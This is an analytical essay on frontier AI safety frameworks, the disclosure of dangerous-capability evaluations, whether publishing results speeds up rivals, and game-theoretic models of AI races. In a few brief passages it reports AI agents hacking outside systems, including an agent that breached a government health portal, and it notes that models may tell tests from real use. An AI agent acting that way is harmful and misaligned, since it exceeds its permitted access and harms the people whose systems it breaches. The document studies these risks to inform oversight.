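Even a perfect model report can't show a breach unless the company's safety framework sets out what the company should have done. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework receives between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and a firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher made the first pass on each part, two others checked the scores for consistency, and the team published a reason for every score.

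Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, so the low scores are not only the result of an impossible standard.

Scores for promises to share evaluation results ranged from 0 to 77 percent. Anthropic scored highest for committing to give summaries to the public and its staff, and to tell the government when a model needed stronger protection. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64 percent. Google DeepMind, which did not commit to publishing results, scored 43 percent.

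Promises of oversight were weaker. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and nine scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored highly for having a board committee responsible for risk. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90 percent for promising annual outside audits. Anthropic scored 75 percent, but its outside reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were sound. SaferAI, which did the scoring, disclosed that it had helped G42 write its framework.

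These scores measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company would score badly if its framework were vague. A careless company could also score well by making promises it didn't keep. The study scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which Anthropic has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that flexible wording may be sensible while nobody knows which safety practices work best. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to letting outsiders hold them to account. This distinction now matters legally because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

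### How many models come with results

The reports that researchers have scored come from companies that publish a lot. In October 2026, the technology research firm SemiAnalysis looked at companies that publish little, searching for safety results on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express reports that the firm found results for 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent, and that only nine had results available at or before launch.

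SemiAnalysis's counting method affects these figures in both directions. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the firm did not extend a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its flagship and released it alongside nine smaller versions would get credit for one release in ten. The total also includes 116 research models. But a published result on privacy or toxic language was enough for a release to count, so even fewer releases had results from dangerous capability evaluations. SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

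SemiAnalysis stressed that the lack of a published result does not prove that a company skipped the test. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but Arab 48 points out that this is different from publishing a result for a particular model. As in Dye's model, outsiders cannot tell companies with bad results from companies with no results. SemiAnalysis also warned against using its percentages to rank the companies, because they name and count their model versions differently.

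SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent count for American companies. The closest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's index, in which seven outside experts graded companies from the United States, China and Europe. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3, where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
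| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | D- |

The grades do not show how often a company publishes its dangerous capability results. The information sharing grade covers topics such as system prompts, lobbying and whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The risk assessment grade is more relevant, but it combines the quality of the tests with the quality of the reporting.

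The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its reviewers reported, for example, that no company had run a volunteer trial on the flagship model that the index covered. They relied mainly on public documents and a voluntary survey, so a company may have run such a trial without disclosing it.

A broader index suggests that openness has declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. However, part of the fall comes from changes to the index that year, which made its criteria harder and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. Its scores also depend partly on what companies disclose about training data and computing power, which have little to do with dangerous abilities.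 The index is therefore weak evidence against Reed and colleagues' impression that safety reporting had become more detailed.

Some companies have published their reports late or not at all. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model report, although Stelling and colleagues note that it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The OpenAI and Google cases, now mainly of historical interest, show that even a leading developer can fail to publish reports consistently. According to The Indian Express, leading American companies still publish reports for only some of their major launches.

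### Internal models and incidents

Missing reports on internal models are harder to notice. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model, which it called "Model 2". Before that, the public could not have known to ask for its test results.

Timing is also hard to check. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the nine companies in its index, had disclosed how the timing of its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI indicated that outside testers finished only "after some period of broad internal use". The disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, even though it reveals a weakness that the other eight companies may share.

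Companies test whether their models misbehave when used inside the company, and Axios reported in September 2026 that most of the results were not public. Readers can't judge from the published cases alone how common the problem is. If a company describes five incidents, readers need to know whether it found them in a hundred test runs or a million, and whether it left out fifty others.

Incidents outside a company can also stay hidden for a time. In September 2026 the Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Information Age reported in November that the breach happened in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. Anyone who judged OpenAI's safety record from public documents in July or August would have missed it.

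### Which breaches outsiders can detect

Outsiders can best detect a breach when the promise is specific and the evidence is public.

| Possible breach | Can outsiders see it in public documents? | Related case |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a model without a promised report | Yes, if the promise is firm | Grok 4 |
| The company weakens its framework to avoid a requirement | They can see the change but often not the motive | xAI and Google DeepMind |
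| The model crosses a threshold and the company omits the safeguards | Only if the company publishes the threshold, the score and the safeguards | Deep Research, where the threshold was missing |
| The testers use poor elicitation | Seldom, unless someone else publishes a better test | Meta's cyber tests |
| The company skips a test or hides a bad result | No, unless it promised to publish that particular result | The 813 Chinese releases with no safety disclosure |
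| Staff use an internal model before testers have finished | Only if the company discloses it | OpenAI's outside testing |

The cases in the table show how much a reader could have learned, and not all of them are breaches. For instance, SemiAnalysis found no disclosure for the 813 Chinese releases, but the companies may have tested many of them and may never have promised to publish the results.

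Comparing old and new versions of a company's documents is one of the more productive methods. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had once defined a threshold for AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the rate of progress seen from 2020 to 2024. The next version of its framework referred only to substantial acceleration over historical rates. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for cyberattacks, which Grok 4 later exceeded. The final version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, had no such thresholds. xAI did not break a promise, because the earlier version was only a draft, but anyone who had kept a copy could see that the thresholds had been removed.

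The same method works on model reports. In its report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it no longer thought one biology test could rule out dangerous ability. Stein-Perlman noticed that in its Claude 4 report, Anthropic gave results from that test and said the models were below the threshold, but did not repeat the warning. Someone who read only the newer report would have had no reason to doubt the test.

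Outsiders can also compare a developer's report with tests published by other organisations. For example, SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of a model and published its conclusion that the potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. If the developer's report had been more reassuring, readers could have asked why.

Critics who count only proven breaches of companies' own commitments will find most of them among the companies with the clearest frameworks. Outsiders can easily check whether a company kept to a numerical threshold or published a promised report for every model, but it is almost impossible to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Scoring the frameworks themselves, as Stelling and colleagues did, partly corrects for this, because a vague promise lowers a company's score even if no one can prove a breach.

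Public documents usually can't reveal the breaches that matter most for preventing a catastrophe, such as a skipped test, a concealed result or an internal model used without the promised safeguards. An outsider with access to the company's evidence might find them. But all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and publish them without suppression.

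## How publishing results could speed up competition

In November 2026, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's outside review of how much AI speeds up research inside the company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster.

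Publishing a result could speed up a rival in at least five ways, each depending on a different part of the result. The right-hand column uses the imagined trial, in which nine of twenty novices succeeded with the model and four of twenty succeeded without it.

| How publication could speed up a rival | What the company would have to publish | In the imagined trial |
|---|---|---|
| The rival learns that an ability is within reach | The threshold finding | The verdict that the model gives novices meaningful help |
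| Investors and politicians take notice | The threshold finding or a striking score | The news that the success rate more than doubled |
| The rival learns how far behind it is | A score on a test that the rival can also run | Nine against four, plus the full protocol |
| The rival trains its own model towards the test | The test, or enough detail to imitate it | The laboratory steps and the marking scheme |
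| The rival copies techniques | The elicitation method, the transcripts or the cause of an improvement | The prompts and tools that the testers used |

No published study has measured how much publishing evaluation results speeds up a rival. The effect would be hard to measure because companies often publish their results on the day they release the model, so a competitor that then hurries out a product may be reacting to the model rather than the report. Results about unreleased models would allow a cleaner test, but there are few of them.

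### Learning what is possible

A threshold finding helps a rival only if the rival doubted that the ability was within reach. Noticing an ability can change a company's plans, as it did at OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 was good at chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps. This motivated OpenAI to develop the ability further and build its reasoning models.

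OpenAI learned this by using GPT-4, though, and its customers could see the same thing, so a published test result would have added little. Rivals can't try an unreleased model, so they learn more from a finding about one. For example, 27 days before Astra came out, rivals heard that it might have reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. They did not learn how OpenAI had trained it, and a company with a comparable model in training may have expected the news anyway.

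### Attracting money and political attention

Some evaluation results reach a very wide audience. METR's time-horizon graph plots the length of the software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long they take people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the method badly flawed but quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the graph "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". When METR added Anthropic's Mythos to the graph, at about 16 hours, people on social media panicked. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that the graph covers only software and that succeeding half the time is a low bar.

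Neither critic shows that this attention led anyone to spend more. The same evidence is missing for METR's report on Anthropic. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and the report appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Such a finding could attract investors as easily as it could alarm regulators. But investors could also judge Anthropic by its products and accounts, and nobody has separated the report's effect from theirs.

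Published data can also lower expectations. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles real research work much worse than influential forecasts had projected. By his account, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. An investor who believed him would have less reason to fund a race. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not released figures of the same detail and quality.

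Politicians may respond to alarming news by calling for caution or by demanding that their own country move faster. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, publicly supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Public support for a slowdown doesn't commit a company to slowing down, however. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amodei's call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

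### Showing who is ahead

A rival can use a published score to judge where it stands only if it can run the same test. Few competitors would recruit forty volunteers and copy a laboratory protocol exactly, so the result of the imagined trial would be a poor guide to who is ahead. Results from a standard question set are a much better guide, and a measure of the training process may be better still.

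OpenAI published such a measure in November 2026, when Pachocki released the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of data. OpenAI tracks it with log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

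Here *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token that actually came next, *p*₂ is the same for the second, and *n* is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40 percent. The model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76, or 47 percent.

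Outsiders learned about OpenAI's training progress from these numbers. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi noticed that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years had come from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

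Rivals could use published results to judge a developer's progress. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining metrics as data that leading companies usually guard as trade secrets. OpenAI's Pachocki conceded that publishing them gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. He wanted developers to agree on limits, defined partly by log-perplexity, that none would cross until they could monitor their models better.

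Microsoft responded by publishing a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the clearest documented case of a competitor using a disclosure to see where it stood, and the public response was more disclosure. Microsoft was unusually able to make the comparison because OpenAI let it use the same test data and both companies divide text into tokens the same way. A company without that data can't make a direct comparison.

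It is too early to know whether any rival changed its training plans. But competitors could learn from the record that pretraining was producing gains again, and Pachocki gave about 0.68 to 0.70 as the next range where he expected new abilities to appear. He attributed the recent gains mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, an explanation too general to help rivals copy them.

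Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, argued that Anthropic should publish its numbers because OpenAI's decision to publish proves that such numbers can't be very sensitive commercially. But the decision shows only that OpenAI thought publishing was worth the drawbacks, and a company in a different position could reasonably disagree. Zvi also points out that securities law made it risky for Anthropic to release new figures in the weeks after its share sale, so its silence may have had nothing to do with racing.

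### Turning a test into a target

If a test is published, a developer may train its model on the questions, which raises the score without adding much real ability. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Amin Karbasi, a chief AI scientist at Cisco, said that if everyone scores 95 percent on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Leaking the questions ruins the test as a safety check, which is a good reason to keep them private, but it doesn't make a rival's model much more capable.

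Acceleration is a bigger concern when developers train on the kind of task a test contains. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for a speed-up on four measures of AI progress and found none on one of them, which is based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML V2. The benchmark allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If so, progress has been fastest on the kinds of task companies train for. But companies would train for software engineering whether or not anyone published a safety test on it, because customers pay for it, and they have no comparable commercial reason to train a model to help make biological weapons.

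The strongest evidence that a public target can speed up research comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest unrelated to safety. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 they have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. METR (2026) notes that developers of much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, adopted one technique from the contest, the Muon optimizer, which adjusts a model during training.

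The speedrun offered contestants a precise goal, a quick way to measure progress and a public history of earlier contributions. A safety report that gives a single score offers none of these, but a company would come much closer to providing all three if it published an automatically graded test of AI research ability along with its best solutions.

### Giving away techniques

Publishing a method can help rivals most directly, since they can use it. Elicitation techniques can greatly improve a model's performance, as the jump in scores on Meta's cyber tests showed. Publishing transcripts also risks distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. A few sample transcripts would help little with this, but a large collection might be useful.

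Anthropic's redactions concerned techniques more than scores. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that revealing exactly what drove the company's speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The published report still included an estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and it disclosed that three unreleased models had finished training between July and October. Rivals could learn a lot from this about Anthropic's pace, but the company was evidently more worried about revealing its methods.

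McCandlish's argument is plausible because competitors would want an explanation of what makes research faster. But it is the company's own judgement about evidence that few outsiders can see, and commercial secrecy would justify the same redactions. He gives both reasons in his statement but does not say which redacted passages each one covers.

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how AI speeds up its research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its AI agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to publish indicators like these. A rival could use the breakdown by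 type of work to decide where to deploy its own agents, though it could also find out by trying them. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than they seem to, since the evidence Anthropic removed may be more specific than anything OpenAI has released.

### Christiano's case for sharing

The debate over acceleration predates these disclosures. In 2023 ARC Evals, a small organisation later renamed METR, was testing whether language models could act as agents that plan steps and use tools to carry out long tasks. It published a description of its work on GPT-4 and Claude but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents. Paul Christiano, who headed its parent organisation, thought it should eventually be much more open. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argued for publishing tasks, scores, accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses,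 and even small improvements in agent design where these were hard to separate from the results.

Christiano argued mainly that people take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. A company that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments also respond largely to evidence of dangerous abilities. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. He made what he called a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. Even at the low end of that range, the harm from acceleration would have to be five times his estimate before sharing did net harm.

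He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. The people pushing AI forward were already working about as fast as money, chips and trained staff allowed, so exciting a few more people would add little. They also knew their models well from daily use, so published results mostly informed everyone else. Recent progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, which did not depend on detailed knowledge of what models could do. Useful ideas also tended to appear anyway. For example, several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release.

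Christiano also argued that some acceleration costs less than it appears to, because work done early no longer remains to be done later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day in the future. He also guessed that a day of preparation would be worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful. The net effect, measured in present days, is then:

0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0

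The result depends heavily on the first guess. Christiano was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9 days returned, so the result ranges from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days.

Commenters on the post mostly disputed a different claim, that language model agents are an unusually safe kind of AI because they work in steps that people can read. One critic expected companies to train agents on the final outcome of long tasks, which would make the agents' reasoning harder to follow, but still thought that sharing information about capabilities was good overall. Another reader suggested a simpler test, whether someone else would soon have done the same thing anyway. Testers add little danger if they carefully try out an agent that hobbyists are about to build, but they may add a lot if they build a better agent than anyone else would have.

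One commenter worried that companies would compete for the highest score on ARC Evals' tests to prove they had the most capable model. The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. A member of the team replied that it had reported how many agents completed each task, which also made models harder to compare. One objection to secrecy was that if safety researchers withheld what they knew about capabilities, their own colleagues could be caught by surprise while the people building AI kept talking to one another.

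Parts of Christiano's argument are now weaker. His calculation assumed that agents were receiving little investment and that very powerful AI was some way off. Companies now invest heavily in agents, and he expected speedups in heavily funded areas to give back less time later. If AI is already so powerful that a later day is worth no more than a day now, then losing a day now and getting half a day back later is still a net loss of half a day. OpenAI's account of how GPT-4's reasoning inspired its later models also shows that knowing a model's abilities can direct research, which Christiano had played down.

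Christiano's critics were partly right about how agents would develop. Epoch AI associates the recent acceleration with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, but also with models that write out their reasoning, as he had hoped.

His claim that published results mainly inform outsiders has held up better. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings at Anthropic led many observers to expect very powerful AI sooner, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. The AI companies had been describing the same trend for some time.

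### A survey of safety researchers

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra asked 47 relatively senior people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI whether a planned set of grants would do more good than harm. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was about to offer the grants for measuring what language models could do in the real world. Cotra expected this work to bring powerful AI closer but thought the benefits were greater, and she wanted to check that she wasn't acting against the judgement of her field.

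| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Did not reply | 17 |

If all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But support was less enthusiastic than the totals suggest. When Cotra asked for a first instinct, 11 of the 30 who replied said they were torn or found the question complicated.

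The survey had serious limits as evidence of what the field believed. Cotra chose the respondents, told them her own view, and worked for a funder that some of them might depend on. The answers were not anonymous, which a reader complained about at the time. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and ARC Evals was not eligible for the grants.

She also asked about funding measurements of general ability, which differs from publishing a company's dangerous results. One respondent was more confident about dangerous capability evaluations than about the grants, because the evaluations do less to advance AI in general. Another supported small experiments but thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million training run on a large variety of games. That respondent was worried about building more capable systems, which publishing a score does not do.

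Nate Soares had no idea whether the grants would help. He feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to an alarming result. By 2026 companies had thresholds and safety frameworks, which gave them at least some way to respond. Cotra, who had since moved to METR, welcomed OpenAI's pretraining record and hoped other companies would follow.

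### The argument over secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would fuel a race, but he later changed his mind. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) considers what would happen if a company built AGI and kept it secret. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task. He expected a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the system was safe, and a similarly tiny group of company leaders and government officials to decide which warnings to take seriously.

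Kokotajlo had come to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could whatever a company announced. He also expected the Chinese government to find out through spying. He noted that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He therefore wanted companies to publish their best internal scores once their models passed an agreed level, explain to the public why they believed the models were safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers use them under close monitoring. He did not want them to release the models' weights, the files that would let anyone run a copy.

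A commenter replied that American AI companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so a rival in the same country might learn a lot from Kokotajlo's measures. The measures could point the rival towards the right research, help it raise very large sums and allow it to distil the leading model. These risks come mostly from what employees might describe and from access to the models. A published score would mainly help the rival raise money.

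Someone else replied that people in the industry and their investors more or less know what is happening, but the public and politicians don't, and without a credible source they can dismiss the news as hype. The same person distinguished between one company publishing alone, which may lose ground, and a rule that makes every company publish. Judging such a rule would require knowing whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind.

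The first commenter also suggested that the companies that protect their secrets well may be the ones that take safety most seriously, so forced openness could hurt careful companies more than reckless ones. On the other hand, companies that could not keep their discoveries secret might invest less in making them, which might slow the whole field. The commenter thought neither point was very strong and was sympathetic to the idea that transparency would probably increase spending on safety.

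The two sides differed mainly over how much transparency would speed up rivals, and neither had a measurement of this effect. METR's findings surprised many observers in 2026, which supports the claim that secrecy keeps outsiders uninformed. That surprise doesn't show that Anthropic's competitors already knew.

### What rivals learn anyway

Competitors can test a model the day it goes on sale. They can't easily repeat a biological weapons test that was run before safeguards were added, but they can measure general ability, which tends to rise along with scores on dangerous tasks. A company that has fallen behind therefore usually already knows it from public benchmarks.

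Competitors can also learn about a model's training from outside estimates, leaks and former staff. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports outside analysts' estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 specialised AI chips at the start of 2025, and that GPT-5 needed less computing power for pretraining than the model before it. Leaked data suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. When commentators declared that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, publicly disagreed. Researchers who join a competitor can bring far more detailed knowledge, though no one has measured how much they pass on.

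For a released model, withholding a score probably hides more from the public than from rivals, which have the staff and money to test the model themselves. Internal models are a harder case. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new ability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and during that time a competitor may know little more than anyone else. Zvi notes that, from Anthropic's released models alone, one could argue that its rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included. The same few data points showed the public that development was speeding up and showed Anthropic's rivals how fast they would have to move to keep up.

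## What models of technology races say about revealing capabilities

No one has measured whether AI developers cut safety work when they learn how close a rival is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) makes the best-known argument that they would. In its mathematical model, a race can become more dangerous as competitors learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. Later models have revised this conclusion.

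### The 2013 model

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each starts with a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

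A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. For *n* teams, the winner's safety level depends on what the teams know:

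| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ ÷ (*en*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* ÷ (*en* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ ÷ *e*, where Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the second team |

The last formula comes from the second team's temptation to overtake. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader chooses the highest safety level at which overtaking isn't worthwhile:

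*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*

### A small lead and a large lead

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and the leader has a capability of 1.5. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75 regardless of its rival's capability, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent.

When both teams can see both capabilities, the risk depends on the size of the lead. If the rival is at 1.4, the lead is 0.1, so the leader's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. If the rival is at 0.5, the lead is 1, so the leader can choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

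In this example, revealing capabilities reduces the danger whenever the rival is less than half as capable as the leader, which happens half the time. It still increases the danger on average, because safety can't rise above 1. A lead of 1.8 is no safer than a lead of 1, so the safety gained when leads are large doesn't fully offset the safety lost when they are small.

The formulas give these average chances of disaster:

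| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50.0% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

In the first race, most of the danger appears when the teams learn their own capabilities, and learning about each other adds only 8 points. An AI company learns what its own model can do by testing it, so taken literally, these numbers would be a stronger argument against running evaluations than against publishing them. Armstrong and colleagues thought the situation in 2013 was close to total ignorance, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies that test their models closely now know much more.

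With five teams, revealing everyone's capabilities adds only half a point to the danger, because the race is already very dangerous. In the last race, revealing them reduces the danger, an exception Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. This happens when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little compared with cutting corners.

### How much a lead is worth

In the 2013 model, even the tiniest lead in score guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a draft released by GovAI, considered this unrealistic, since research involves luck. They revised the paper a year later as *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). In both versions, two teams compete, and the better score only makes winning more likely:

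chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

Here *d* is a team's lead in score and *m* is decisiveness, which sets how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each team has an even chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a team wins 62 percent of the time at *m* = 5 and 88 percent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

Decisiveness matters because it determines how much a team gains by cutting corners. When two equally capable teams know each other's capabilities, the equations give both a safety level of 2 ÷ (*me*), up to 1. For bitter rivals (*e* = 1), that is 0.2 at *m* = 10 and 0.5 at *m* = 4. The right-hand column below shows the solution to the same equations for a leader that is one point more capable.

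| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster, equal rivals | Chance of disaster, lead of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 18% |
| Unlimited (2013 model) | 100% | 0% |

Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposing effects. Rivals compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut more corners on safety if they discover that they are close. Lower decisiveness greatly weakens the second effect, because close rivals gain less by cutting corners. However, lower decisiveness somewhat increases risk when the lead is large, because the weaker team takes few precautions and now sometimes wins.

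When capabilities are secret, lower decisiveness helps less, because a weak team doesn't know it is far behind and keeps taking risks in the hope of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated races with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, and found that secrecy was safer only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, the race was safer if the teams knew each other's capabilities, until decisiveness became so low that nobody took risks in either case.

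The 2013 result holds at values that the draft calls extreme, though that description is debatable. At *m* = 6, a team that takes only half the possible precautions beats an equally capable, fully careful rival 95 percent of the time. Nobody has measured whether AI development is more or less predictable than the race in this example.

Emery and colleagues suggest that whether to hide a lead depends on how predictable the route to very powerful AI is. If developers can get there by running known methods on more computing power, a lead is probably decisive, and hiding it reduces the danger. If there are many possible routes and nobody knows which will work, openness is safer. OpenAI's pretraining improved unexpectedly fast in 2026, which is some evidence of unpredictability, at least for outsiders.

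Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race and secrecy safer near the end. If so, the case for revealing capabilities gets weaker as very powerful AI gets closer.

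### When losers can cause a disaster

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This describes AI poorly, since a company in second place can also build a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore made overall safety in their model depend partly on the loser. They found that the more safety depended on the loser, the more dangerous the race was, whatever the teams knew.

The main reason is what the draft calls moral hazard. A team that takes precautions bears the full loss of speed, but when safety depends on both teams, its precautions protect it less. Each team therefore leaves more of the work to the other, much as countries do with cutting carbon emissions. If neither team knows any capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both teams' precautions count equally, each team chooses 55 percent of the safety it would choose if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided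 neither safety level reaches the maximum.

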